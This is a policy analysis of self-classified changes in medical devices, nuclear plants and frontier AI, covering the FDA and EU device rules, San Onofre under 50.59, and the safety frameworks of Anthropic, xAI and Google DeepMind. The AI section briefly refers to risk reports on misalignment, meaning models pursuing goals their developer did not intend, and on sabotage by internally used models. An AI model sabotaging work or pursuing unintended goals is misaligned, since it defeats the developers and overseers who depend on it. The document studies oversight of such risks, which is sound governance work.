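ICU Medical acquired two infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs to patients at a controlled rate, when it bought Smiths Medical in January 2022. The FDA had last cleared them in 2011 and 2013. After adverse-event reports and a Class I recall, the most serious kind, the company distributed new software to correct faults that affected fluid delivery, set off false alarms and interrupted treatment.

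In April 2023 the company assessed the software update for one of the pumps and concluded that it created new risks or significantly modified existing ones, and that it involved a new or altered safeguard against significant harm. The company's own procedure called for a 510(k) in that situation. According to FDA's *ICU Medical* (2025), the warning letter that followed an inspection in summer 2024, the company recorded the change in its internal files and did not submit a 510(k). It also added a statement to the labelling that the FDA had not reviewed the software, but the agency called this statement insufficient.

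The company's own answers pointed to a new 510(k), so it is hard to call this a disagreement about which changes need one. There is also no direct evidence of commercial pressure. ICU Medical may have wanted to avoid the cost of a submission or to get the repair to hospitals quickly. The labelling suggests it was not trying to hide the missing review. The Minnesota Star Tribune (2025) reported that the company was working to fix the problem.

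The risk that a repair would create a new fault was serious here, because a recall spreads new software to many hospitals. But waiting for a review would have left those hospitals using faulty pumps or doing without them. The rule would be easier to defend if the FDA could promise a very fast answer in such cases.

The case also shows a limit of checking classifications alone. A reviewer who looked only at ICU Medical's answers would have found little to correct, because the violation was the company's failure to do what those answers required.

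### The sealed duodenoscope

A duodenoscope is a flexible tube that doctors pass down a patient's throat to reach the ducts of the liver and pancreas. A small moving part at the tip, the elevator, helps them guide instruments, but its crevices are hard to clean. In 2010 Olympus began selling a new model, the TJF-Q180V, with the channel that serves the elevator sealed, and did not file a new 510(k) for it.

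The FDA found out about Olympus's scopes only in late 2013 or early 2014, according to a CNN report cited in MPO's *FDA claims Olympus failed to obtain clearance for scopes linked to superbug* (2015). iRhythm's algorithm had been in use for almost three years when investigators arrived, and ICU Medical's assessment was fifteen months old. These are only the cases the FDA caught, so they don't show how long other wrong decisions have gone unnoticed.

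Olympus said that FDA policy had not required a new application for its modification. An FDA official told CNN that the company had "clearly made these modifications to make the device safer", although they seemed not to have worked. The public evidence therefore suggests honest disagreement more than commercial pressure. Under the FDA's 2017 guidance, intending to make a device significantly safer would itself have been a reason to file a new application.

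Olympus applied for clearance at the FDA's request, and the agency received the application in November 2014. The company kept selling the device. In early 2015, a hospital at the University of California, Los Angeles, linked duodenoscopes to an outbreak of drug-resistant bacteria in which two patients died. MD+DI later reported that such outbreaks had followed the introduction of scopes with sealed channels, which proved especially hard to disinfect. Democratic staff of the Senate health committee investigated. Olympus said the staff had made an important contribution but that it did not agree with all their conclusions.

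Nobody has shown that the missing 510(k) caused the infections. The FDA wrote in *Updated Information for Healthcare Providers Regarding Duodenoscopes* (2015) that it had no evidence of a connection at that time, and that patients had caught infections after procedures with scopes from all three manufacturers. A reviewer in 2010 might have asked Olympus to prove that hospitals could clean the sealed design, or might have accepted the company's reasoning that a sealed channel would keep bacteria out.

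By 2015 the FDA had also lost much of its power to act. American doctors performed about 500,000 of these procedures a year, and the agency feared that removing the Olympus model would leave too few scopes, so it allowed sales to continue during the review. It cleared the device in January 2016, with changes to the design and labelling. Olympus (2016) then announced it would replace the elevator mechanism in scopes already in use at American hospitals.

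## Who judges changes to medical devices in Europe?

An American device maker can keep a letter to file in its own records until an FDA investigator asks for it. In the European Union, the makers of most devices above the lowest risk class also answer to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess medical devices. A notified body can stop some changes before the altered device reaches a patient, but the maker chooses and pays the notified body.

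### An assessor that the maker hires

The main law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation. It replaced two older directives and took effect on 26 May 2021. It divides devices into four risk classes, and the class determines whether a notified body must take part in the assessment before the maker may attach the CE marking. This marking lets a product move freely within the Union. For most devices, no government agency reviews the design before sale.

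An authority in each member state designates and supervises the country's notified bodies. Each designation covers only certain types of device. By December 2025, member states had designated 51 notified bodies under the Regulation, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a plan to simplify the rules on devices.

A maker asks a notified body for a quotation, as it would any other supplier. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977*, adopted in May 2026, requires the quotation to include the estimated cost of the assessment, the usual cost of later surveillance and a timetable. If the cost will rise by more than 10 per cent, the notified body must warn the maker in advance and explain why.

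A notified body's assessors don't work for the device maker, so they are more independent than Boeing's authorized representatives. But a device maker that dislikes its notified body can take its next device to another one, whereas Boeing had to return to the FAA with its next aircraft.

### Changes to a device certified under the Regulation

How much a notified body knows about a device depends on the device's class. For the highest-risk devices and most implants, it examines every technical file. For most medium-risk devices, it examines a sample of the files and audits the company's quality management system, its procedures for designing, making and checking products.

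The rules on changes follow the same division. A maker must report any plan for a substantial change to its quality management system or to the range of devices that its certificate covers. For devices with certificates of their own, the notified body also reviews changes to the device itself. In May 2026, the European Commission set time limits for both kinds of review:

- The notified body has 30 days to approve the change or decide that it needs further assessment.
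- Any further assessment may take 90 days.
- The notified body then has 20 days to issue a supplement to the certificate, if the change requires one.

The limits add up to 140 days, but a review can last much longer. The 30 days begin only when the notified body has complete documentation, and the 90 days only when it starts the extra work. It can pause the count up to five times during these two stages to wait for answers from the maker, and again whenever it needs the opinion of a regulator or an expert panel. If the notified body misses a deadline, the maker still can't go ahead with the change, because the notified body must continue the review until it reaches a decision.

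The maker and the notified body both classify changes. The maker decides whether a change is substantial enough to report, and the notified body decides how much review a reported change needs. The notified body's decision is an external check made before the maker sells the altered device, but it covers only the changes that the maker reports.

The hypothetical oxygen monitor with the twelve-second filter would probably be a medium-risk device, so the notified body might have examined another product in the company's range and never opened the monitor's file. The company would have to decide whether five lines of code amount to a substantial change to its quality system or its range of devices, and it could easily decide that they don't.

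### Older devices, and what a significant change costs them

Many devices on the European market still have certificates under the old directives. The Union has repeatedly extended the deadline for replacing them, because notified bodies lacked the capacity to reassess every device and many makers were not ready. Under Article 120 of the Regulation, makers can keep selling these "legacy devices" until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class. One of the conditions is that the device has had no significant change in design or intended purpose since 26 May 2021.

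If a maker significantly changes a legacy device, it can't sell the altered version under the old certificate and must first certify it under the Regulation, which has stricter requirements for clinical evidence. The maker therefore has a strong reason to call a change insignificant. It also has a reason not to change the device at all, so hospitals may have to tolerate a known nuisance until the transition ends.

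The manufacturer decides whether a change is significant, according to *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023). This guidance is not legally binding and comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the national authorities. It says that a manufacturer that considers a change not significant must justify that view, document its reasoning and show it to a national authority on request. This process resembles the American letter to file.

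The notified body then verifies the classification, and when it does so depends on its arrangements with the maker. Some changes need its approval in advance, while it checks others during regular surveillance, when the altered device may already be in use. A maker that is in doubt should ask the notified body, which may confirm in writing that the change is not significant and that the old certificate remains valid, but can't issue a new or supplemented certificate. For certain low-risk devices that never had a notified body under the old rules, the maker can draw up a statement listing its non-significant changes itself.

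### Twelve seconds under the European charts

The guidance has a main flowchart and five subsidiary ones. Under the main chart, corrective actions that a national authority has assessed and accepted, such as repairs to a dangerous fault, don't count as significant changes. Under American rules, by contrast, a change meant to make a device significantly safer probably needs a new 510(k). ICU Medical's repairs to its infusion pumps show why the European approach is attractive. An official still examines the repair, but the maker can fix a fault without first recertifying the whole device.

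Any other change goes through whichever of the five charts apply, and counts as significant if any one of them gives that result:

- Chart A covers intended purpose. Dropping a use is not significant, but adding a new use or a new group of patients is.
- Chart B covers design. A change to the control mechanism, operating principle, energy source or alarm system is significant, as is any other design change that worsens the balance of benefit and risk.
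- Chart C covers software.
- Chart D covers substances and materials.
- Chart E covers sterilisation, including packaging and shelf life.

Suppose that the oxygen monitor is a legacy device and that no authority has accepted the twelve-second filter as a corrective action. The intended purpose stays the same, so the company passes chart A and goes to the software chart.

Under Chart C, an update is significant if it makes a major change to the operating system or a component, introduces a new architecture, changes an algorithm, or replaces user input with an automatic control loop. It is also significant if it adds a new interface, medical feature, connection to other equipment or way of presenting data, or if it harms the balance of benefit and risk. Making a filter average over twelve seconds instead of six changes an algorithm, so that update is significant.

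The explanatory text is less strict than the chart. In the text, the MDCG counts an algorithm change as significant if it affects the device's operating principles or control and may alter diagnosis or treatment. The MDCG lists a change that affects control but alters neither diagnosis nor treatment as non-significant. The company could therefore argue that a few seconds' delay won't change how anyone treats the patient, and that fewer false alarms improve the balance of benefit and risk.

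The argument is weak, because a nurse who hears the alarm later may treat the patient later. The guidance also allows major software changes to go through chart B, which lists "handling of alarm situation" as an example of significant change. The company should probably treat the update as significant, but someone who wanted the other answer could find a sentence in the guidance to support it.

The design chart in the European guidance explicitly lists silencing an alarm system as a significant change, so nobody has to interpret a broader category to reach that result. Such an entry would have been useful to Nihon Kohden, whose Silence Alarms function led to a dispute with the FDA over what a control mechanism is.

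Unlike the FDA's guidance, the European charts include no instruction to add up successive small changes. The monitor's maker would still have to answer the question about algorithms each time it lengthened the filter. But if the changes were less obvious, it could pass the charts each time and end up with a very different device.

### Industrial silicone in breast implants

All these charts depend on the manufacturer disclosing the change. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, did not disclose its change. It had appointed the German notified body TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system. In 2010, the French authorities found that PIP had been making implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. Many thousands of women had received PIP implants.

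Under the old directive, a manufacturer had to tell its notified body about changes to an approved design, so PIP should have reported the different silicone. Chart D in today's guidance treats a changed material in a long-term implant as significant, so the change would now be easy to classify. But clearer guidance would not have helped, because PIP was hiding the material.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, sued the notified body, TÜV Rheinland, for €40,000 because PIP was by then insolvent. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to interpret the directive, and its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* describes how TÜV Rheinland had checked PIP. TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business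 records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the unapproved silicone. This is plausible, though a company willing to deceive its assessor might also have falsified its invoices.

The Court ruled that the directive did not generally require notified bodies to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply, the notified body had to take all necessary steps to meet its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who use the devices, but left it to national law to decide when a patient could claim compensation from one.

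National courts had already disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*, in the National Law Review, reports that a commercial court in Toulon held the company liable to French victims in 2013, whether or not PIP had deceived it. Every German court that had considered the PIP cases by the time the article appeared had found TÜV Rheinland not liable. Schmitt lost on appeal partly because the judges thought regular announced visits were enough when nobody suspected anything.

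The 2017 ruling gave notified bodies a duty to investigate warning signs but no general duty to look for them. This is a serious weakness when a firm conceals a change, because an assessor that never reads the purchasing records may never see a warning sign. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* describes how the judgment created doubt about whether surprise audits were needed.

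### Too lenient, or too slow and costly?

The PIP case lends support to the complaint that assessors are too lenient when manufacturers pay them, but it doesn't show that the fee caused the failure. A notified body that demanded invoices when its rivals did not would have been less attractive to manufacturers. However, the directive required little, and an assessor paid by the state might also have made eight announced visits without checking the invoices. Experiments on auditors paid by their clients can better separate the effect of payment from the effect of weak rules.

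The Medical Device Regulation tightened the rules on designating and supervising notified bodies. Very few bodies had been designated when it took effect, and the European Commission says this created bottlenecks in certification. The stricter rules were probably one reason there were so few, since a body had to meet them before it could certify anything under the Regulation.

Mondaq's *The EU Medical Device Shake‑Up* (2026), an advisory for manufacturers, attributes certification backlogs to limited capacity and unclear rules, and reports that complexity and cost have led some companies to reconsider selling in Europe. Manufacturers and their advisers have an interest in making these complaints. But the European Commission also found large, often unexplained differences in how long notified bodies take, and the EU has repeatedly extended its own deadlines, which it would have been unlikely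 to do if certification had been running smoothly.

Both complaints can be true, since an assessor can take a year over the paperwork and still fail to notice that a maker used the wrong silicone. The shortage of notified bodies may also have made assessors less dependent on their clients, because a maker can't credibly threaten to leave when every body has a queue. As more bodies obtain designations, makers will wait less and regain some bargaining power.

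The 2026 regulation could add to this effect. Notified bodies are to publish reports on their timelines and on how their final charges compare with their quotations, so that manufacturers can see which bodies are quick and keep to their quoted prices. Patients would benefit more from knowing how often each body finds a change that its client should have reported, but the reports don't cover this. Without that figure, it is also hard to tell how far the complaint about leniency still holds.

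### The reform proposal of December 2025

Under the Commission's proposal, a notified body would have to distinguish between changes the maker can make without telling anyone, changes it must report but can make without approval, and changes that need approval first. Where appropriate, the maker and the notified body would also agree on a predetermined change control plan, as American makers can with the FDA.

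The middle group is a good idea. A maker would probably be more willing to report a borderline change if reporting it didn't delay the release, and the notified body would at least know about the change. The maker would presumably still decide which group each change belongs to, but it would use categories that the notified body had drawn up, not just the word "substantial".

Other parts of the proposal would make it harder to discover a wrong decision. For medium-risk devices, notified bodies would examine the file of one representative device for a whole group or the maker's entire portfolio, and would no longer systematically examine such files during surveillance. Where there are no safety issues, they would audit the maker only every two years, and could do so remotely. The proposal would also abolish the five-year limit on certificates and replace renewal with periodic reviews in proportion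 to the device's risk. At present, a notified body looks at changes to the device when it renews a certificate, and may notice one that the maker never reported.

Supervision of notified bodies would also change. Teams of national officials, Commission experts and experts from other member states would help designate notified bodies and help monitor them at least every two years. Full reassessment every five years would end. The Commission could also set the level and structure of notified bodies' fees. This would limit price competition, but the maker would still choose its notified body.

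Yeo (2026), in *EU Notified Bodies Say MDR/IVDR Proposals Would Carry Increased Risk*, reported in April that notified bodies expected the reform to bring greater risks to public health and higher costs in the long run. Their association, Team-NB (2026), proposed rewarding manufacturers for good compliance instead. Notified bodies earn money from the audits that the reform would cut, so their warning should be treated with the same caution as the manufacturers' complaints. Like the FAA's new ODA procedures, rewarding good compliance risks making companies look safe because they are rarely checked.

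The proposal is not yet law. On 1 July 2026, the member of the European Parliament responsible for it published a draft report with more than 130 amendments, according to Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026). None of the main amendments Mondaq describes concerns the three groups of changes. When the committee discussed the report on 14 July, some members called for more simplification and others wanted to restore patient protections. Trevino, in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, still described the package as under debate on 21 September.

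The proposal would weaken one protection, the unannounced audit. The Regulation now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits even when they suspect nothing, but under the proposal these visits would be "for-cause". This would largely restore the position the Court described in 2017, when a notified body had to act on evidence but had no general duty to visit unannounced. The change would save money at the many companies that have nothing to hide. But TÜV Rheinland had no recorded suspicion of PIP during its eight announced visits, so a for-cause rule would probably not have led it to make an unannounced one.

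## How do nuclear plants classify their own changes, and who inspects the result?

The owner of an American nuclear reactor classifies its own changes, as an American device maker does, and no outside body has to agree before it goes ahead. But the owner faces more routine scrutiny afterwards than the device maker does. At least every two years, it must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a summary of each evaluation it has written, and NRC inspectors must read a quota of its decisions.

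### From screening to licence amendment

The rule is section 50.59 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, known in the industry as 50.59. It measures each change against the plant's final safety analysis report, in which the owner describes how the plant works and analyses possible accidents. The owner must keep this report up to date.

The owner first screens the change. Suppose it replaces an emergency cooling pump. An identical replacement counts as maintenance, so 50.59 doesn't apply, according to *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015), a report by three senior NRC officials. But if the new pump takes longer to reach full flow, engineers may have to redo the accident calculations to show that the reactor will still get enough water. Under guidance that the industry wrote and the NRC endorsed, a change that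 needs such a reanalysis counts as adverse, and the owner must write a full evaluation.

Under the eight criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the owner then needs the NRC's approval if the change would do any of the following:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or the consequences of an accident that the safety report already covers (two criteria)
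- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or the consequences of a malfunction in equipment important to safety (two criteria)
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result (two criteria)
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
- depart from a method of calculation that the safety report describes

The owner also needs approval if the change affects the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence. The NRC approves such a change by amending the licence. It announces the request, members of the public can ask for a hearing, and NRC staff write their own safety evaluation. The owner's classification therefore determines whether the NRC reviews the change and whether the plant's neighbours can object to it.

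If an owner finds that a change would need an amendment, it may redesign the change to avoid one. The three NRC officials see no safety concern in this, because a change that meets none of the criteria adds little risk. Their argument is good when the redesign removes the danger, but weaker when it only avoids the wording of the criteria.

The owner must keep its written evaluations of changes to the plant until the licence ends. But NRC staff told the agency's inspector general in 2014 that the rule requires no record of a screening, although industry guidance recommends keeping one. Only about five of the 475 screenings at an average reactor each year lead to an evaluation, so about 99 per cent of an owner's screening decisions need not appear in its reports to the NRC.

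### What inspectors read, and how they grade mistakes

Inspectors can look at the other 99 per cent, but they see very few. The fullest description of their work is the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014), an inquiry into the steam generators at a Californian plant. Under the procedure in force from 2008, a team visited each plant every three years. It reviewed 6 to 12 evaluations, 12 to 25 changes that the owner had screened out, and 5 to 15 permanent modifications. The NRC allowed 172 to 212 hours for each inspection.

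At average rates, a plant with two reactors would produce about 30 evaluations and 2,850 screenings in three years. Even the largest sample would cover less than 1 per cent of the screenings, too few to catch most isolated errors. Inspectors choose the items they think matter most for safety instead of drawing them at random. This makes them more likely to find a dangerous mistake, but nobody can calculate the owner's error rate from what they find. They also usually arrive when the owner has already made the change or is about to.

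The NRC grades violations by their effect on safety. The least serious are "minor", followed by Green findings, which have very low safety significance, and White findings, which have low to moderate significance. An NRC review of twelve years of 50.59 inspections counted 138 findings of low significance nationwide. The former head of the NRC's reactor office took this as evidence that inspectors were catching mistakes and that none was particularly dangerous. Another senior official suspected that inspectors' training might partly explain why there were so few findings compared with the huge number of decisions.

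The two-yearly 50.59 summaries received even less attention. NRC project managers were supposed to read them within 90 days, alongside the owner's updates to its safety report. The NRC Office of the Inspector General checked 21 recent updates and found that staff had reviewed five on time and had taken more than a year to review nine others. Only two of the reviews mentioned the summaries. One project manager thought another group at headquarters read the summaries, and another thought regional inspectors used them for a different purpose.

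### San Onofre's new steam generators

Southern California Edison ran two large reactors at San Onofre, near San Clemente. Each had two steam generators, in which hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the water around them, making steam to drive a turbine. The tube walls also keep the radioactive water separate from the steam. The original generators were wearing out, so in 2004 Edison ordered replacements from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries as part of a project expected to cost about $680 million.

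In June 2006, Edison told the NRC that it would replace the generators under 50.59. This was normal. Since 1989, 53 of the 65 American plants with steam generators had replaced them this way, and only six replacements had followed a licence amendment. But the new generators differed from the old ones. Each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, a different tube alloy and redesigned bars to limit vibration.

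Edison's screening identified only three matters for evaluation, all about methods of calculation. Edison marked the first seven criteria "N/A", answered "no" to the eighth, and concluded that it could install the generators without an amendment. It still needed the NRC's approval for related changes to the technical specifications.

One of the three matters was a switch from ANSYS to ABAQUS, two computer programs for calculating mechanical stress. Under 50.59, an owner may adopt a different method without approval only if the NRC has approved that method "for the intended application". If the owner alters an element of its existing method, it need only show that the results are essentially the same or more cautious. To decide whether the switch needed approval, Edison therefore first had to classify it as a different method or an altered one, and that choice determined what it had to prove.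 Edison chose the second category and reported that the two programs agreed to within 1 per cent. NRC inspectors later decided that the switch belonged in the first.

### The inspection of 2009

Three NRC inspectors visited San Onofre from 24 August to 4 September 2009, around the time installation began at Unit 2. They sampled 35 items, including the steam generator evaluation, and found nothing wrong.

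The team leader and one member had become fully qualified inspectors about fourteen months earlier, and the third was still qualifying. The inspector assigned to the steam generators had joined the NRC straight from college, and this was roughly his second 50.59 inspection. He spent two or three days reviewing the package. The NRC had no formal course on such inspections, only individual study and on-the-job training.

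The NRC Office of the Inspector General later compared Edison's screening with the plant's safety report and found at least 14 changes to calculation methods that the screening did not list. When the inspector was shown some of these, he said he would now question Edison about them and would immediately issue a violation if Edison had no justification. Two NRC experts who read the package at the office's request also found unsupported general claims of improvement. One said that if he had reviewed the package in 2009, he would have told Edison that its documents were inadequate, perhaps early enough for Edison to fix them before installation.

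The missing explanations don't prove that Edison needed an amendment. Some of the 14 changes might have passed a screening, and the 2009 team may have asked good questions and received answers that nobody recorded. One of the experts doubted that the hours allotted were enough to properly review such a large package, so inexperience probably explains only part of what the team missed.

### A leak, and two grades for one error

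On 31 January 2012, less than a year after workers finished installing Unit 3's new generators, operators detected a leak in one of them and shut the reactor down. The escaping gas exposed a member of the public to an estimated 0.00005 millirem of radiation, against a yearly limit of 100. But inspections found that tubes had been rubbing against each other and their supports, and eight tubes in Unit 3 failed pressure tests. Unit 2 was already shut for refuelling, and its tubes also showed unexpected wear. Edison spent more than a year trying to restart Unit 2, then announced on 7 June 2013 that it was closing both reactors permanently.

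A design error had caused the wear. Conditions inside the generators were harsher than the designers' model predicted, and the flow made the tubes vibrate into one another. The NRC cited Edison for failing to verify the design. It rated the finding White for Unit 3 but the less serious Green for Unit 2, because the same error had not yet caused a leak there. Inspectors treated the unexplained change of computer program as a minor violation because they saw no reasonable likelihood that it would ever have required approval.

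Grading violations by their consequences helps the NRC focus on danger, but it poorly measures how well an owner classifies its changes. An owner that skips a required explanation and happens to avoid serious consequences is treated almost the same as one that made a trivial mistake.

### Did Edison need an amendment, and would one have helped?

NRC officials never agreed whether Edison should have asked for approval. The leader of the team that investigated the leak thought the evidence his team had reviewed showed no need for an amendment, though he allowed that the team might have missed something. The acting head of the reactor office said he couldn't tell either way. A former deputy head of the NRC's regional office believed the design had caused more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of a malfunction, which would have required an amendment. Some of his colleagues agreed but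 thought it unfair to penalise Edison for something it hadn't known at the time.

The investigators closed the question about the computer program, ABAQUS, because the NRC had approved it for "similar" applications at other plants, although the rule requires approval for the "intended" application. The regional office later argued that an approval at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas met the rule. Two experts whom the inspector general consulted still thought the investigators should not have closed the question.

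A more serious weakness is that an owner that describes less in its safety report has fewer methods it can later be accused of changing. One investigator looked at how Edison had modelled the flow of water and steam, where the decisive error lay. He found that the safety report did not describe the method used for the original generators, so legally Edison had not departed from it. Dapas and colleagues acknowledge that the safety report contained little detail on the generators, partly because manufacturers treat their design criteria as proprietary.

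NRC officials disagreed about whether a review would have exposed the error. The former head of the regional office thought it would have. Reviewers look at the void fraction, the share of a water-and-steam mixture that is steam. San Onofre's acceptance limit was 95 per cent, and he said no other plant went above 90, so somebody would have asked about it. He and his former deputy said the NRC would not have approved the generators as designed. The acting head of the reactor office and the region's current deputy head doubted that a review would have found the problem, because reviewers may accept the output of an owner's model without discovering a mistake in it.

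These views can be reconciled. A reviewer could have questioned an unusual number without finding the faulty code. But the answer to that question might well have relied on the same code, which made conditions in the generators look milder than they were. An amendment would have given the NRC a better chance of finding the error, but everyone who estimated that chance did so after the tubes had failed.

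In their 2015 review, Dapas and colleagues concluded that 50.59 was adequate because its purpose is to decide who reviews a change, not to verify its design. They promised training for inspectors and clearer guidance for owners, but no general increase in inspection hours. The former regional head wanted to go further and require an amendment for major components of the reactor's cooling system. A fixed list would leave less room for argument, as the European list of significant changes to alarms does for medical devices. The argument against such a list is that dozens of other plants had replaced their steam generators under 50.59 without similar trouble.

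### Fewer inspection hours

The NRC is now reducing its inspections. On 25 March 2026 its commissioners voted for a set of changes. Together with steps taken in 2025 and proposed cuts to security inspections, these reduce baseline inspection hours (the minimum every plant receives) by 38 per cent. The agency's fact sheet, *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), gives two reasons: plants have performed better since 2000, and some inspections take many hours but find very little. The agency was also acting on the 2024 ADVANCE Act and on a presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens. At least two resident inspectors will stay at each operating plant.

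The cuts to engineering inspections probably matter most for 50.59, because the 2009 team came from an engineering branch. NRC staff had proposed merging two kinds of engineering inspection into one yearly visit, which would have cut the annual average from 280 hours to 175. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, the commissioners chose a visit every three years instead. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argued that other inspections could sample engineering work when necessary. Since 2025, inspectors have also aimed for the minimum number of samples in each procedure, rather than a number between the minimum and the maximum. Under the 2008 ranges, that would mean six evaluations and twelve screened-out changes per visit.

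The commissioners asked for a review of the new engineering inspections after 24 months. If the NRC spreads the inspections evenly, about a third of plants will not have had one by then.

In the same vote, the commissioners changed the test for whether a problem is "more than minor" and so belongs in an inspection report. The NRC expects to document fewer findings of very low significance as a result. The change will save time on paperwork errors, and owners must still correct every violation. The agency justified fewer inspections partly on the grounds that past ones had found little, but San Onofre's 2009 inspection also found nothing. From now on, a falling number of findings could reflect safer plants, shorter visits or the new test.

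### Using risk calculations to classify changes

On 1 July 2026 the NRC proposed two changes to 50.59 as part of a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. The first would let owners use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often combinations of failures would lead to serious accidents. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that an owner could use the estimated frequency of core damage, or of a large early release of radioactivity, to show that a change does not cause a "more than minimal increase" in risk. The owner would also have to consider safety margins and backup protections. The method would be optional and would supplement the existing safety analysis. The NRC argues that the method would better separate changes that need review from those that don't.

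The inspector who reviewed San Onofre's generators thought two people could read "more than a minimal increase" in completely different ways, and wanted the rule to give a specific value. A numerical test would do that, but the owner would make the calculation, and the result would depend on what the owner believed about the new equipment. In 2009 Edison believed its tubes would not wear out, so a risk model using that belief would probably have shown no increase.

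The second proposal would let owners change some calculation methods without approval if they follow an NRC-approved programme for testing their models and measuring the uncertainty in the results. The NRC objects that, under the current rule, owners may need an amendment just to use a better tool than the one in their safety report. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) quotes the agency's description of the result as "licensee-led evaluations".

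This would relax the only criterion that Edison evaluated in any detail. It could still be an improvement. 50.59 did not require Edison to justify its flow model to the NRC, but a strict programme could require an owner to compare such a model with measurements from real steam generators. Whether the change is an improvement depends on how demanding the approved programmes are and whether inspectors check that owners follow them. The public could comment until 31 August 2026, and Nieh expects the commissioners to consider a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027.

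## How do frontier AI developers decide whether a model update needs new safety tests?

The owner of an American nuclear plant classifies its own changes, but the NRC wrote the criteria it must apply. A frontier AI developer usually writes the criteria as well as applying them. It sets them out in a safety framework, a public document that describes how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such a document. A developer can also rewrite its framework, subject to any legal duties. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026.

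### "Significantly more capable"

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers every model it has released to the public and gives test results for each. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model for which it has already published a risk analysis.

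A different trigger applies to models that only Anthropic's staff use. If Anthropic determines that such a model's risks of sabotage or of automating research "significantly exceed" those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish. The 30 days run from that determination, not from the day its staff began using the model, so taking longer to decide would also delay publication.

These are duties to publish, and the policy has no list of updates that need new tests before release. Anthropic issues a system card with each new model, but the policy doesn't define when an altered model becomes a new one. It also sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". The Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, makes the judgement calls on how to interpret it. The officer and the chief executive then make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate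 and whether a release can go ahead.

Suppose Anthropic trained a released model further on laboratory manuals, and the model became a little better at planning experiments. Someone at the company would decide that the gain was not significant, and the update would go out. A medical device maker that made the same decision would at least have to record its reasons in a letter to file, but Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to record why an update fell short of the trigger.

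The updated model would still have to appear in the next Risk Report. Each report describes the company's models as they stood on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date might not appear in one for about seven months. DeepSeek's frequent releases under one name suggest that a developer could make several more updates in that time.

The next report might not contain much about the update either, because Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, in which case it would only have to justify the grouping. The chapter on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developer did not intend) in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, deals mainly with two models, Mythos 5 and an unnamed "Model 2". The section on all other models takes up about a page of nearly sixty. That may be reasonable, since a weaker model probably adds little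 to the risk, but it depends on Anthropic having grouped its models correctly.

Anthropic's policy handles gradual change well. It compares a new release with the models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, not just with the previous version. A series of small, unanalysed updates could therefore add up to a significant change, as it can under the FDA's rule.

Outsiders see some of this reasoning. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report if a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, calls the first condition a very high bar in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with a say in how Anthropic is run, can also ask for a review. METR has commented on a Risk Report. According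 to thezvi's October 2026 blog post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. The check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could report that an analysis was late but would not normally ask whether an update that was not analyzed should have been. An employee who thought an update should have been analyzed could complain anonymously, and the board receives a summary of such complaints every quarter.

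### What the other developers promise

xAI, which makes the Grok models, commits itself to less. Under xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), it conducts a full risk assessment at least once a year. It "may also conduct smaller-scale model evaluations" at certain points, including the release of an updated model, a serious incident, or a new use of the model that materially increases risk. The list is sensible and covers changes that involve no new training, but "may" leaves xAI free to do nothing at any of these points.

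Elsewhere in the framework, xAI requires evaluation before releasing its models to the public. If an updated model counts as a new release, this rule would require the tests that the other passage makes optional. xAI doesn't specify whether an update counts as a new release, or who decides. It promises that the results of its assessments "will be documented", but that would not cover a decision to run no tests.

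Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an "exceptional increase in capabilities". According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, an outside summary of a later version, a model's first external deployment or a meaningful jump in capability triggers an evaluation.

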